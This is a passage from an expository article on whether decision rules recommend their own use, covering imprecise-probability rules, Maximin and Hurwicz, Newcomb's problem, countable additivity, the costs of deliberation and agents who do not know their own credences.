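| Choice at prices from 0.4 to 0.8 | Average result if it rains | Average result if it is dry |
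|---|---|---|
| Buy below 0.6 and refuse above it | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Refuse below 0.6 and buy above it | 0.38 | −0.22 |

All three strategies buy the bet 60 per cent of the time, but the one in the top row buys it at the lowest prices, so it does better than the other two whether or not it rains. E-Admissibility forbids the other two and permits this one, because it maximises expected utility for a credence of 0.6. Under this rule, a person may buy at 0.7 and may refuse at 0.5, but she may not plan to do both over whole ranges of such prices.

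The coin toss fails for a general reason. For each function in the credal set, there are usually some problems in which E-Admissibility permits an act that the function ranks below another. Anyone who gives every permitted act some chance of being chosen will sometimes pick such an act, so no function in the set ranks her strategy highest. The same applies to someone who never tosses a coin but has exact credences about which permitted act she will take. In his Locke Lecture, Pettigrew notes that for any range of credences in this kind of bet, every credence in the range ranks using the midpoint above choosing at random.

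### A charge withdrawn

In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew called both E-Admissibility and Maximality self-undermining. He gave each rule a single score by assuming that an independent tie-breaker would settle any choice the rule left open. In the cases he plotted, all with two acts and two states, every function in the credal set gave expected utility theory with the midpoint credence a higher score than either rule. In an example with three acts, Maximality ranked E-Admissibility above itself.

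The 2025 paper withdraws the strong form of the charge. It evaluates separately each strategy for picking among the options a rule permits, and finds that E-Admissibility and Maximality both permit some of these strategies. They often forbid others, which makes them weakly self-undermining. Pettigrew and colleagues say in their abstract that the popular rules for imprecise probabilities "never straightforwardly undermine themselves", but their own Ellsberg example shows that Γ-Maximin does. The draft's objection still applies to anyone who picks at random when a rule permits several options.

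### Maximality and Wald's theorem

Maximality forbids a strategy only if every function in the credal set favours the same alternative, so we need stronger assumptions to reach a similar result. Pettigrew and colleagues make two. First, the person has exact credences about which problem she will face, and these are independent of the state. Second, for any probability function over the states, those credences give probability zero to facing a problem in which two acts tie for the highest expected utility. The bet on rain meets the second condition because, for any given credence in rain, buying and refusing tie at only one price, and each exact price has probability zero.

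Under these assumptions, Maximality permits only strategies that are certain to maximise expected utility for a single probability function. The proof uses a version of Abraham Wald's 1947 *complete class theorem*. According to Wald's theorem, under suitable conditions, an option has the highest expected utility for some probability function exactly when no other option is better in every possible state.

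To apply the theorem, we calculate a strategy's average result in each state, as in the table of strategies for the bet on rain. If a strategy never maximises expected utility under any probability function, some other strategy has a better average result in every state. That strategy has a higher expected utility under every function in the credal set, so Maximality forbids the first. For example, tossing a coin yields 0.40 if it rains and −0.20 if it is dry, while buying below 0.6 yields 0.42 and −0.18.

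The usual version of the theorem assumes that all random mixtures of the options are available. Pettigrew and colleagues avoid this assumption by ruling out ties. Without ties, a small change in a person's probabilities makes only a small change in the average results of her best strategy, so there are no gaps for mixtures to fill.

Without these assumptions, Maximality can permit much more. It forbids the usual strategy for Ellsberg's urn if each problem has a 50 per cent chance of arising, but permits all four strategies if the first problem has only a 10 per cent chance. Even when the assumptions hold, the probability function that a strategy follows need not belong to the credal set. If the set contained only the credences 0.4 and 0.8, Maximality would let a person buy at any price below 0.6, whereas E-Admissibility would not.

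A defender of either rule might say that a person's credences about her own future picks are imprecise too. We would then have to evaluate a set of strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues find that a natural extension of E-Admissibility forbids such a set unless all its members follow the same probability function. Maximality can permit it, because the functions in the credal set rank single strategies differently. But it is hard to see how anyone could carry out a set of strategies. She might toss a coin of unknown bias, but learning the bias would make her strategy precise, and Maximality might then forbid it.

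### Does coordination have any value?

Defenders of E-Admissibility can accept these results and say that a person should coordinate her choices across the problems she might face. The obvious objection is that she will face only one of them. If the price turns out to be 0.7 and she buys, it seems irrelevant that she would have refused at 0.5.

In the bet on rain, she has a good reason to coordinate her choices even if she doesn't care about consistency for its own sake. Before she knows the price, coordinating them improves her average result whatever the weather, and this holds under every function in her credal set.

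The answer is weaker in another example from Pettigrew and colleagues. Suppose a person's credal set contains only two functions, which give rain probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. She has an even chance of facing each of two problems. Each offers her £10 or a bet. The first problem's bet pays £20 if it rains, and the second's pays £20 if it is dry. E-Admissibility permits either act in either problem, but forbids a plan to take the £10 in both, because another plan has a higher expected value on each function. If the probability of rain is 0.6, a plan to bet on rain in the first problem and take the £10 in the second is worth an expected £11. If it is 0.4, a plan to take the £10 in the first and bet on dry weather in the second is worth the same.

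Maximality permits the safe plan because no single plan is better according to both functions. E-Admissibility forbids it for the same reason that it forbids not betting on the coin of unknown bias. Someone who finds that reason unconvincing for a single choice is unlikely to accept it for a plan. E-Admissibility's verdict is also sensitive to small changes in the credal set. If the set included a credence of 0.5, E-Admissibility would permit every plan, because each has an expected value of £10 on that credence.

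Coordination also makes the rule less useful to people who adopted credal sets to defend the usual choices in Ellsberg's problems. With the £1 bonus, an expected utility maximiser bets on red only if her credence in black is at most 7/30, and on black or yellow only if it is at least 13/30. E-Admissibility permits each choice by itself, but it forbids planning to make both if the agent is sure that each problem has some chance of arising and is independent of the colour drawn.

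Once a person coordinates her choices, it is not obvious how she differs from someone with exact credences. *Permissivists* about credences hold that everyone should have a single probability function, but that the evidence often leaves several to choose from. A permissivist who settles on a credence of 0.6 in rain will buy the bet at any price below 0.6, and so will an E-Admissibility user who chooses that strategy. Pettigrew says that if she makes such a plan and keeps to it, her position amounts to a version of permissivism.

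Pettigrew and colleagues reply that the E-Admissibility user can choose as if she had an exact credence without having one. At a price of 0.5, a permissivist with a credence of 0.6 prefers to buy. The E-Admissibility user has no preference, and would still have none if the price were a penny lower. She would also let someone with a credence of 0.45 choose for her, while the permissivist would expect to lose by doing so. But these differences are only in her attitudes before she settles on a plan. If she keeps to the plan, nobody could tell from her choices that her beliefs were indefinite.

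### Maximin and the Hurwicz rule

Some rules are meant for people who cannot assign even imprecise probabilities. Maximin compares acts by their worst results. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a more flexible rule that also counts the best result. It gives each act the score

$$\lambda \times \text{best result} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{worst result},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the person's optimism. When $\lambda$ is 0, the rule is the same as Maximin.

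Maximin recommends its own use whenever each problem could arise in any state. In every problem, it picks an act whose worst result is at least as good as that of any other available act. The worst result of the whole strategy is the worst of these results, so replacing any pick with another act could lower it but not raise it.

The Hurwicz rule does not always recommend its own use. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1/2 and a person may have to choose between a gamble that yields 0 or 10 and a sure 4. The gamble scores 5, so the rule requires it. But suppose she will receive 10 if she does not face this choice. A plan to take the gamble has a worst result of 0 and a best result of 10, so it scores 5. A plan to take the sure 4 has a worst result of 4 and a best result of 10, so it scores 7. The gamble scored higher than the sure 4 only because it could yield 10, and both plans already include that possibility.

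Pettigrew shows that the Hurwicz rule permits its own use when a person might face any problem with two acts, two states and utilities between 0 and 1. Whatever strategy she adopts, she might face a problem in which both acts yield 0 in the actual state, or one in which both yield 1. Every strategy therefore has the same worst and best results, and so the same score. This means the rule permits every strategy, including one of always picking the act with the lowest score.

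Maximin can also permit an act when another is at least as good in every state and better in some. If one act yields 0 or 1/2 and another yields 0 or 1 in the same two states, Maximin permits either, because both have a worst result of 0. Pettigrew fixes this by also banning such dominated acts, and the stricter rule still passes the test. Suppose another strategy dominated one that follows the stricter rule. Then in some decision problem, the other strategy's pick would dominate an act that the stricter rule permits, which is impossible because the rule bans dominated acts.

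Banning dominated acts does not make Maximin sensitive to probabilities. Suppose the patient with two possible illnesses is writing instructions for her doctor, and there is a one in a million chance that the doctor will have only a placebo, which has a utility of 0 against either illness. Every set of instructions then has a worst result of 0, so Maximin lets her ask for Medicine 2 if both medicines are in stock, although it would require Medicine 1 if she made that choice herself. The ban does not rule out asking for Medicine 2, because each medicine is better than the other against one of the illnesses.

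## What the result assumes about acts, learning and costs

The proof that expected utility theory recommends its own use treats choosing a strategy for picking acts as an ordinary choice among Savage's acts. It assumes that the strategy affects the world only through the acts it picks, that using it takes no money, time or effort, and that the person knows her own credences. If any of these assumptions fails, the theory may recommend another way of choosing.

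### When an act is a sign of the state

A cyclist is deciding whether to lock her bicycle. If the states are "somebody steals it" and "nobody steals it", leaving it unlocked is better in both, because it saves her trouble. This reasoning fails because a lock makes theft less likely. Savage could fix the problem by choosing different states, such as "a thief will take the bicycle only if it is unlocked". Locking the bicycle doesn't affect whether that is true.

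Choosing different states does not help with Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if they expected you to take it alone and leave an open box containing 1,000 dollars. Suppose the predictor is right for 99 per cent of the people who make each choice.

| Act | The closed box contains $1 million | The closed box is empty |
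|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Savage's formula uses the same credences for both acts, so taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever those credences are. But your choice is strong evidence of what is in the closed box, even though it cannot change the contents, so act-state independence fails.

Richard Jeffrey's *evidential decision theory*, published in 1965, drops the assumption. It weights each result by the probability of the state *given* that you perform the act. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box, and would do so even if the predictor were right just 50.1 per cent of the time.

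*Causal decision theory* drops the assumption in a different way. Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 version, which built on a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker, uses the probability that a state *would* hold if you performed the act. The million is either in the box already or not, so the probability that it is there is the same for both acts, and the theory recommends taking both boxes. In 1999, James Joyce developed a general framework in which the two theories use the same expected utility formula but differ in what it means to suppose that you perform an act. Under both theories, the cyclist should lock her bicycle, because locking it both prevents theft and is evidence that it won't be stolen.

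### Why a causal theorist would pay to become a one-boxer

Suppose a follower of causal decision theory hears about the predictor a day before the prediction, and someone offers her a pill that will make her take only the closed box. If she refuses the pill, she will take both boxes, the predictor will probably foresee this, and she can expect 11,000 dollars. If she swallows it, she can expect 990,000. By her own theory, she should pay any price below 979,000 dollars for the pill, even though it will make her act against that theory when she chooses.

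The self-recommendation proof does not apply in this case. It compares two strategies problem by problem and assumes that changing a pick in one problem does not change the probability of any state. Here, changing the pick raises the probability that the closed box is full from 0.01 to 0.99.

Pettigrew and colleagues reply that the pill changes the decision problem she later faces, whereas instructions to a stockbroker do not. The timing of the prediction supports this reply. If the predictor has already made the prediction, the causal theory recommends giving instructions to take both boxes, which is also what it would recommend if she chose in person. It recommends against its own choices only when she picks her strategy early enough to influence the prediction. But the reply defends the test by limiting its scope, since Pettigrew and colleagues claim only that a correct theory should not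 undermine itself when the choice of strategy neither affects later problems nor provides evidence about them.

The evidential theory recommends taking one box both before and after the prediction when the first box is opaque, but it has a similar problem when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts a million dollars in the first box only if they expect you to leave the 1,000 dollars behind when you see the million. Before the prediction, the theory recommends a plan to leave the 1,000 dollars, which is worth about 990,000 dollars, over a plan to take everything, which is worth 11,000. Once you see the million, your choice provides no further evidence about what is in the box, so the theory recommends taking everything.

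In his Locke Lecture, Pettigrew raises the worry that every theory of rational choice that doesn't assume act-state independence may undermine itself. Functional decision theory may be an exception. It compares options by what would follow if your decision procedure gave different answers, and it recommends leaving the 1,000 dollars in both versions. But a predictor could reward people for not using functional decision theory, whatever they chose, and its users would then have reason to abandon it if they could do so in time. Someone could offer such a reward for abandoning almost any theory, so failing in this way doesn't necessarily make a theory a bad guide to choice.

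### Decisions that change the person who makes them

Another response is to include the chooser's state of mind in the decision problem. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. His *reflexive* models represent how a person's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her acts. These states also lead to the prediction, so a person who considers which state of mind to be in can count the million among its effects. A traditional causal theorist will object that the state of mind the predictor examined is in the past by the time the person stands before the boxes.

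Spohn applies the same idea to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day. You will have the money before the afternoon, so you will have no reason to drink the toxin when the time comes. If you foresee this, you will struggle to form the intention. Spohn defends drinking the toxin on causal grounds.

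Spohn's *Reflective choice* (2025) covers changes in both beliefs and desires. He argues that a strategy, in the most general sense, should depend on the decision situations the person may come to be in, rather than on external events. In *Strategic Rationality*, he had already proposed that a person planning in this way must rank possible future situations as superior or inferior. Reflective choice is a rule for using these rankings. Ulysses, for example, has himself tied to the mast because he regards the desires the Sirens would give him as worse than his present ones. Someone starting piano lessons may also expect her tastes to change, but think the later tastes better informed and let them guide her future choices.

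The self-recommendation proof does not include such a ranking, because it evaluates every pick by the person's current utilities. If those utilities will change, always maximising expected utility at the time may look bad in advance. Spohn argues that neither choosing the best strategy in the ordinary way nor predicting one's later choices, as a sophisticated chooser does, is adequate in general. His own rule needs a further judgement about which changes are improvements, and Savage's axioms do not supply one.

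### When an offer is evidence

The earlier proof also assumed that facing a particular decision problem is no evidence about the state. This is often false. If a stranger offers you an expensive-looking watch for 20 dollars, the offer itself is a reason to think the watch is fake.

The investor whose broker must buy either a bond or some shares has credence 0.6 that the shares will rise and 0.75 that their price will be low. Suppose a high price suggests that well-informed buyers expect a rise. Her credence in a rise is 0.96 given a high price and 0.48 given a low one. Weighted by her credence in each price, these figures still average 0.6.

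| Instructions | Expected utility if the price is no evidence | Expected utility if the price is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy the shares | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Buy the shares only at the low price | 5.75 | 4.85 |
| Buy the shares only at the high price | 4.75 | 5.65 |
| Always buy the bond | 5 | 5 |

The instruction to buy only at the low price was the best and is now the worst. An investor who ignored the information in the price, and kept a credence of 0.6 in both cases, would still follow it. By her present credences, she would do better to let someone else choose.

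Expected utility theory avoids this if she updates her credences by conditionalization. Let $b$ be her credences about combinations of states and decision problems. The expected utility of a strategy $\sigma$ is then

$$EU(\sigma) = \sum_D b(D) \sum_s b(s \mid D)\,u(\sigma(D)(s)).$$

The inner sum is the expected utility of the act that $\sigma$ picks in problem $D$, calculated with the credences she will have on learning that she faces $D$. Choosing the best act by those credences in every problem maximizes each inner sum, and therefore the total. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that a strategy has the highest expected utility exactly when the person is certain that it will pick an act that is best by those credences. In the example, an investor who conditionalizes buys the bond at the low price, where the shares are worth 4.8, and the shares at the high price, where they are worth 7.6.

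The description of each problem must include everything she will have learned by the time she chooses. If she will read the morning's news, two mornings with the same price but different news count as two problems. Otherwise, she would have information that her instructions to her broker could not depend on, and Good's theorem implies that she might expect to do better by choosing in person.

### Infinitely many problems

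Savage did not require countable additivity, the rule that for an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their individual probabilities. This makes no difference to the result if a person might face only finitely many decision problems, but part of the result can fail if there are infinitely many.

Suppose someone will face one of the problems numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives each a credence of zero. In problem $n$, she can choose a utility of $1/n$ or 0. The theory requires her to choose $1/n$ whichever problem she faces, but the strategy of always doing so has an expected utility of zero, for the same reason as the act described earlier that yields $1/n$ in state $n$. The strategy of always choosing 0 also has an expected utility of zero. The theory therefore permits her to adopt a strategy that violates it in every problem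 she could face.

The weaker half of the result still holds here. If there are finitely many states, utilities have limits, and the problem is independent of the state, the theory always permits a strategy that does at least as well as any other, although it may also permit bad ones.

Pettigrew and colleagues assume countable additivity to restore the stronger half. Suppose a strategy has a positive probability of picking an inferior act. We can collect the problems in which the pick loses more than 1, then those in which it loses more than 1/2, more than 1/3, and so on. Together, these collections contain every problem with an inferior pick, so by countable additivity at least one of them must have a positive probability. If that collection has probability $q$ and its losses are greater than $1/k$, the strategy loses more than $q/k$ on average.

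Even the weaker half may fail if the problem can be evidence about the state, as a construction by the mathematician Lester Dubins shows. Somebody tosses a fair coin, hides it, and prints a whole number on a ticket. If the coin landed heads, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If it landed tails, each number has probability zero, which finite additivity allows. After seeing the ticket, you may accept a bet that gains 1 unit of utility on heads and loses 3 on tails.

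Whatever number you see, its probability was positive after heads and zero after tails. Conditionalization therefore makes you certain of heads, and you accept the bet. Before you see the ticket, your credence in heads is 1/2, so always accepting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, while always refusing has an expected utility of 0. Always accepting is thus impermissible under expected utility theory before you see the ticket, even though it is the only strategy that maximizes expected utility once you have seen it, whatever its number.

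Savage's axioms allow these credences. A defender of the theory can rule them out by adopting countable additivity, but can then no longer treat every whole number as equally probable. This seems a small loss for a theory of choice, since the alternative is to be sure that you will change your mind about the coin whatever number you see.

### When thinking has a price

The test also assumes that using a theory costs nothing. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) quotes a 1967 remark in which Savage considered a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with expected utility theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if this cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox.

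Costs can change the theory's advice, as when a traveller books a hotel room. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes a person who looks at rooms one at a time and takes the first that costs less than 150 dollars, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This is *satisficing*, or settling for an option that is good enough. The traveller might reject an excellent 100-dollar room six miles away and accept a barely adequate one for 149 dollars.

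Suppose a full comparison of the rooms finds one with an average utility of 100 but takes time and effort worth 15. The simple rule finds one with an average utility of 90 and takes time and effort worth 2. The full comparison is then worth 85 and the simple rule 88, so under expected utility theory, the traveller should use the simple rule. Mistakes can also make the simple rule better. Suppose neither method took any time or effort, but one time in five she miscalculated in the full comparison and booked a room worth only 40. The full comparison would then average 88, while the simple rule would still average 90 if she applied it reliably.

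In general, if $c(\sigma)$ is the expected cost of using strategy $\sigma$, its value is

$$\sum_D \mu(D)\,EU(\sigma(D)) - c(\sigma).$$

Following the theory's advice in every problem maximises the sum, but it need not maximise the sum minus the cost of calculating. When that cost is zero, the theory again recommends its own choices. With a free and perfect calculator, the traveller would therefore give up her simple rule, but a theory such as Buchak's would still have a conflict between plans and choices.

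Sunstein (2023) describes some ways to reduce the combined cost of deciding and making errors in *Second-Order Decisions*. A firm rule takes thought in advance but little when each decision arises, so it suits a long series of similar decisions. Small, reversible steps require little thought at either stage and suit people who lack reliable information. Delegating moves the effort to someone else, which makes sense if that person has the time and expertise. Sunstein warns that these costs include anxiety, guilt and lost responsibility as well as time, and that no simple scale measures them all. An expected utility maximiser still has to compare them, and may find this as hard as the original decision.

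Even if the traveller's rule for choosing a room is rational, it is a further question whether booking that room is rational. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation costs more than it is worth. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing, called behaviour "procedurally rational" if it results from appropriate deliberation, which suggests that booking the adequate room is rational because the rule was. Thorstad objects that this confuses the rationality of a rule with the rationality of the choices it produces. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Trusting quick judgements may be reasonable in general without making this answer reasonable.

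The theory can recommend the simple rule without recommending every room the rule selects, if we treat these as separate questions. If the traveller learns at no cost that the rejected room is better, she can book it.

### Deciding how to decide

If choosing a hotel room takes effort, so does choosing a rule for choosing one. Lipman begins with a man who can take either 100 dollars or a bet that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 dollars if it is not. Someone who knew everything that follows from the rules of arithmetic would know which to take, but the man does not.

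Suppose he thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not. Without testing it, each option has an expected value of 100 dollars. If he first finds out whether the number is prime, he has an equal chance of receiving 100 or 200 dollars, an average of 150. A test is therefore worth up to 50 dollars to him. But he may not know how long the test will take or whether his computer can perform it. He could buy a book about algorithms, but he would have to decide whether the book is worth buying, and so on.

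Lipman describes this regress as a series of decision problems. The first contains only the two payments. The second adds ways of calculating, the third adds ways of choosing a calculation, and each stage also adds the man's uncertainty about the new options. To represent uncertainty about arithmetic, Lipman includes logically impossible states, such as one in which a composite number is prime. Calculation eliminates some of these states.

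The series may still be incomplete after infinitely many ordinary stages. Lipman proves that if we continue far enough beyond these, into *transfinite* stages, we reach a problem that already contains every way the man could resolve his uncertainty about it, so another level adds nothing. The series is a device for building an accurate model of the options as the man sees them, and he does not have to work through it. Lipman argues that we can then consistently suppose that he takes the option he thinks best. This gives a qualified answer to Savage's question about paradox.

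Thorstad doubts that the completed problem resembles anything a person with limited time faces. Thinking about higher levels quickly becomes more demanding and less useful. Lin points out in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that people in daily life stop at some finite level, and that we need to explain what makes stopping rational. Lipman's theorem shows that a complete model exists, but it does little to help someone decide whether to think for another minute.

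The regress is harmless when thinking takes no time or effort. Choosing a strategy for choosing strategies is another decision problem, so the self-recommendation proof applies to it too. Expected utility theory therefore recommends the same acts however many levels we add.

### People who do not know their own credences

A person might calculate perfectly and without effort, yet still not know how confident she is. Few people could tell a credence of 0.52 from one of 0.53 by introspection. Isaacs and Levinstein show in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* that such ignorance can make an expected utility maximiser lose money for certain.

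In their example, Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 ("high") or 0.4 ("low"), and she thinks each is equally likely to be her actual credence. Either way, she treats the weather as independent of her credence. So if her credence is high, she gives a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to "it will rain and my credence is low". She can buy two bets for 25 cents each. The first pays a dollar if it rains and her credence is low, and the second pays the same if it stays dry and her credence is high.

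If her credence is high, she values the first bet at 30 cents and the second at 20, so she buys the first, which cannot win because her credence is not low. If her credence is low, the values are reversed, so she buys the second, which cannot win because her credence is not high. She loses 25 cents in either case.

Jane could avoid the loss by refusing both bets, so by her own credences she should prefer that policy to "maximise expected utility with whatever credences I have". The earlier proof still holds, because it concerns strategies that name a definite act. If her credence is high, the instruction "buy only the first bet" has an expected gain of 5 cents, the highest of any such instruction. But she does not know that following expected utility theory means buying only that bet, and thinks there is an even chance that it would lead her to buy the other one.

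Isaacs and Levinstein propose a "self-confident" version of expected utility theory. It uses a person's credences *conditional on* her actual credences, utilities and available acts, even if she does not know what these are. If Jane's credence is high, the calculation excludes the possibility that it is low. The second bet then has a 0.4 chance of winning and is worth 40 cents, so under this theory she should buy it. If her credence is low, she should buy the first bet. She gains 75 cents in two of the four possible cases and loses 25 cents in the other two. Her expected gain is 25 cents by either set of credences.

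The argument uses Good's theorem. A person with given credences expects to choose at least as well by using those credences conditional on some truth as by using the credences alone, even if she never learns which truth it is. Isaacs and Levinstein note that this result applies when we specify the credences themselves, such as 0.6 in rain, but not always when we describe them only as "my credences, whatever they are", because a person may not trust credences she cannot identify.

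The advice depends on facts the chooser may not know, so it is fair to ask how she could follow it. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that ordinary expected utility theory has the same difficulty, since its advice also depends on Jane's actual credences. They add that an engineer could build a robot that chose in the self-confident way without knowing its own credences. But the advice can seem bizarre to the person receiving it. A self-confident chooser would bet her life for a nickel that her credences are exactly what they are, even though she might well expect to die.

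If Jane knew her credences, conditioning on them would change nothing, and the two theories would agree. Her difficulty, like the traveller's, therefore comes from a human limitation. But her calculations involve no errors or costs, so a test that excludes only those still includes her case. To exclude it, the test must also assume that she knows her own credences.
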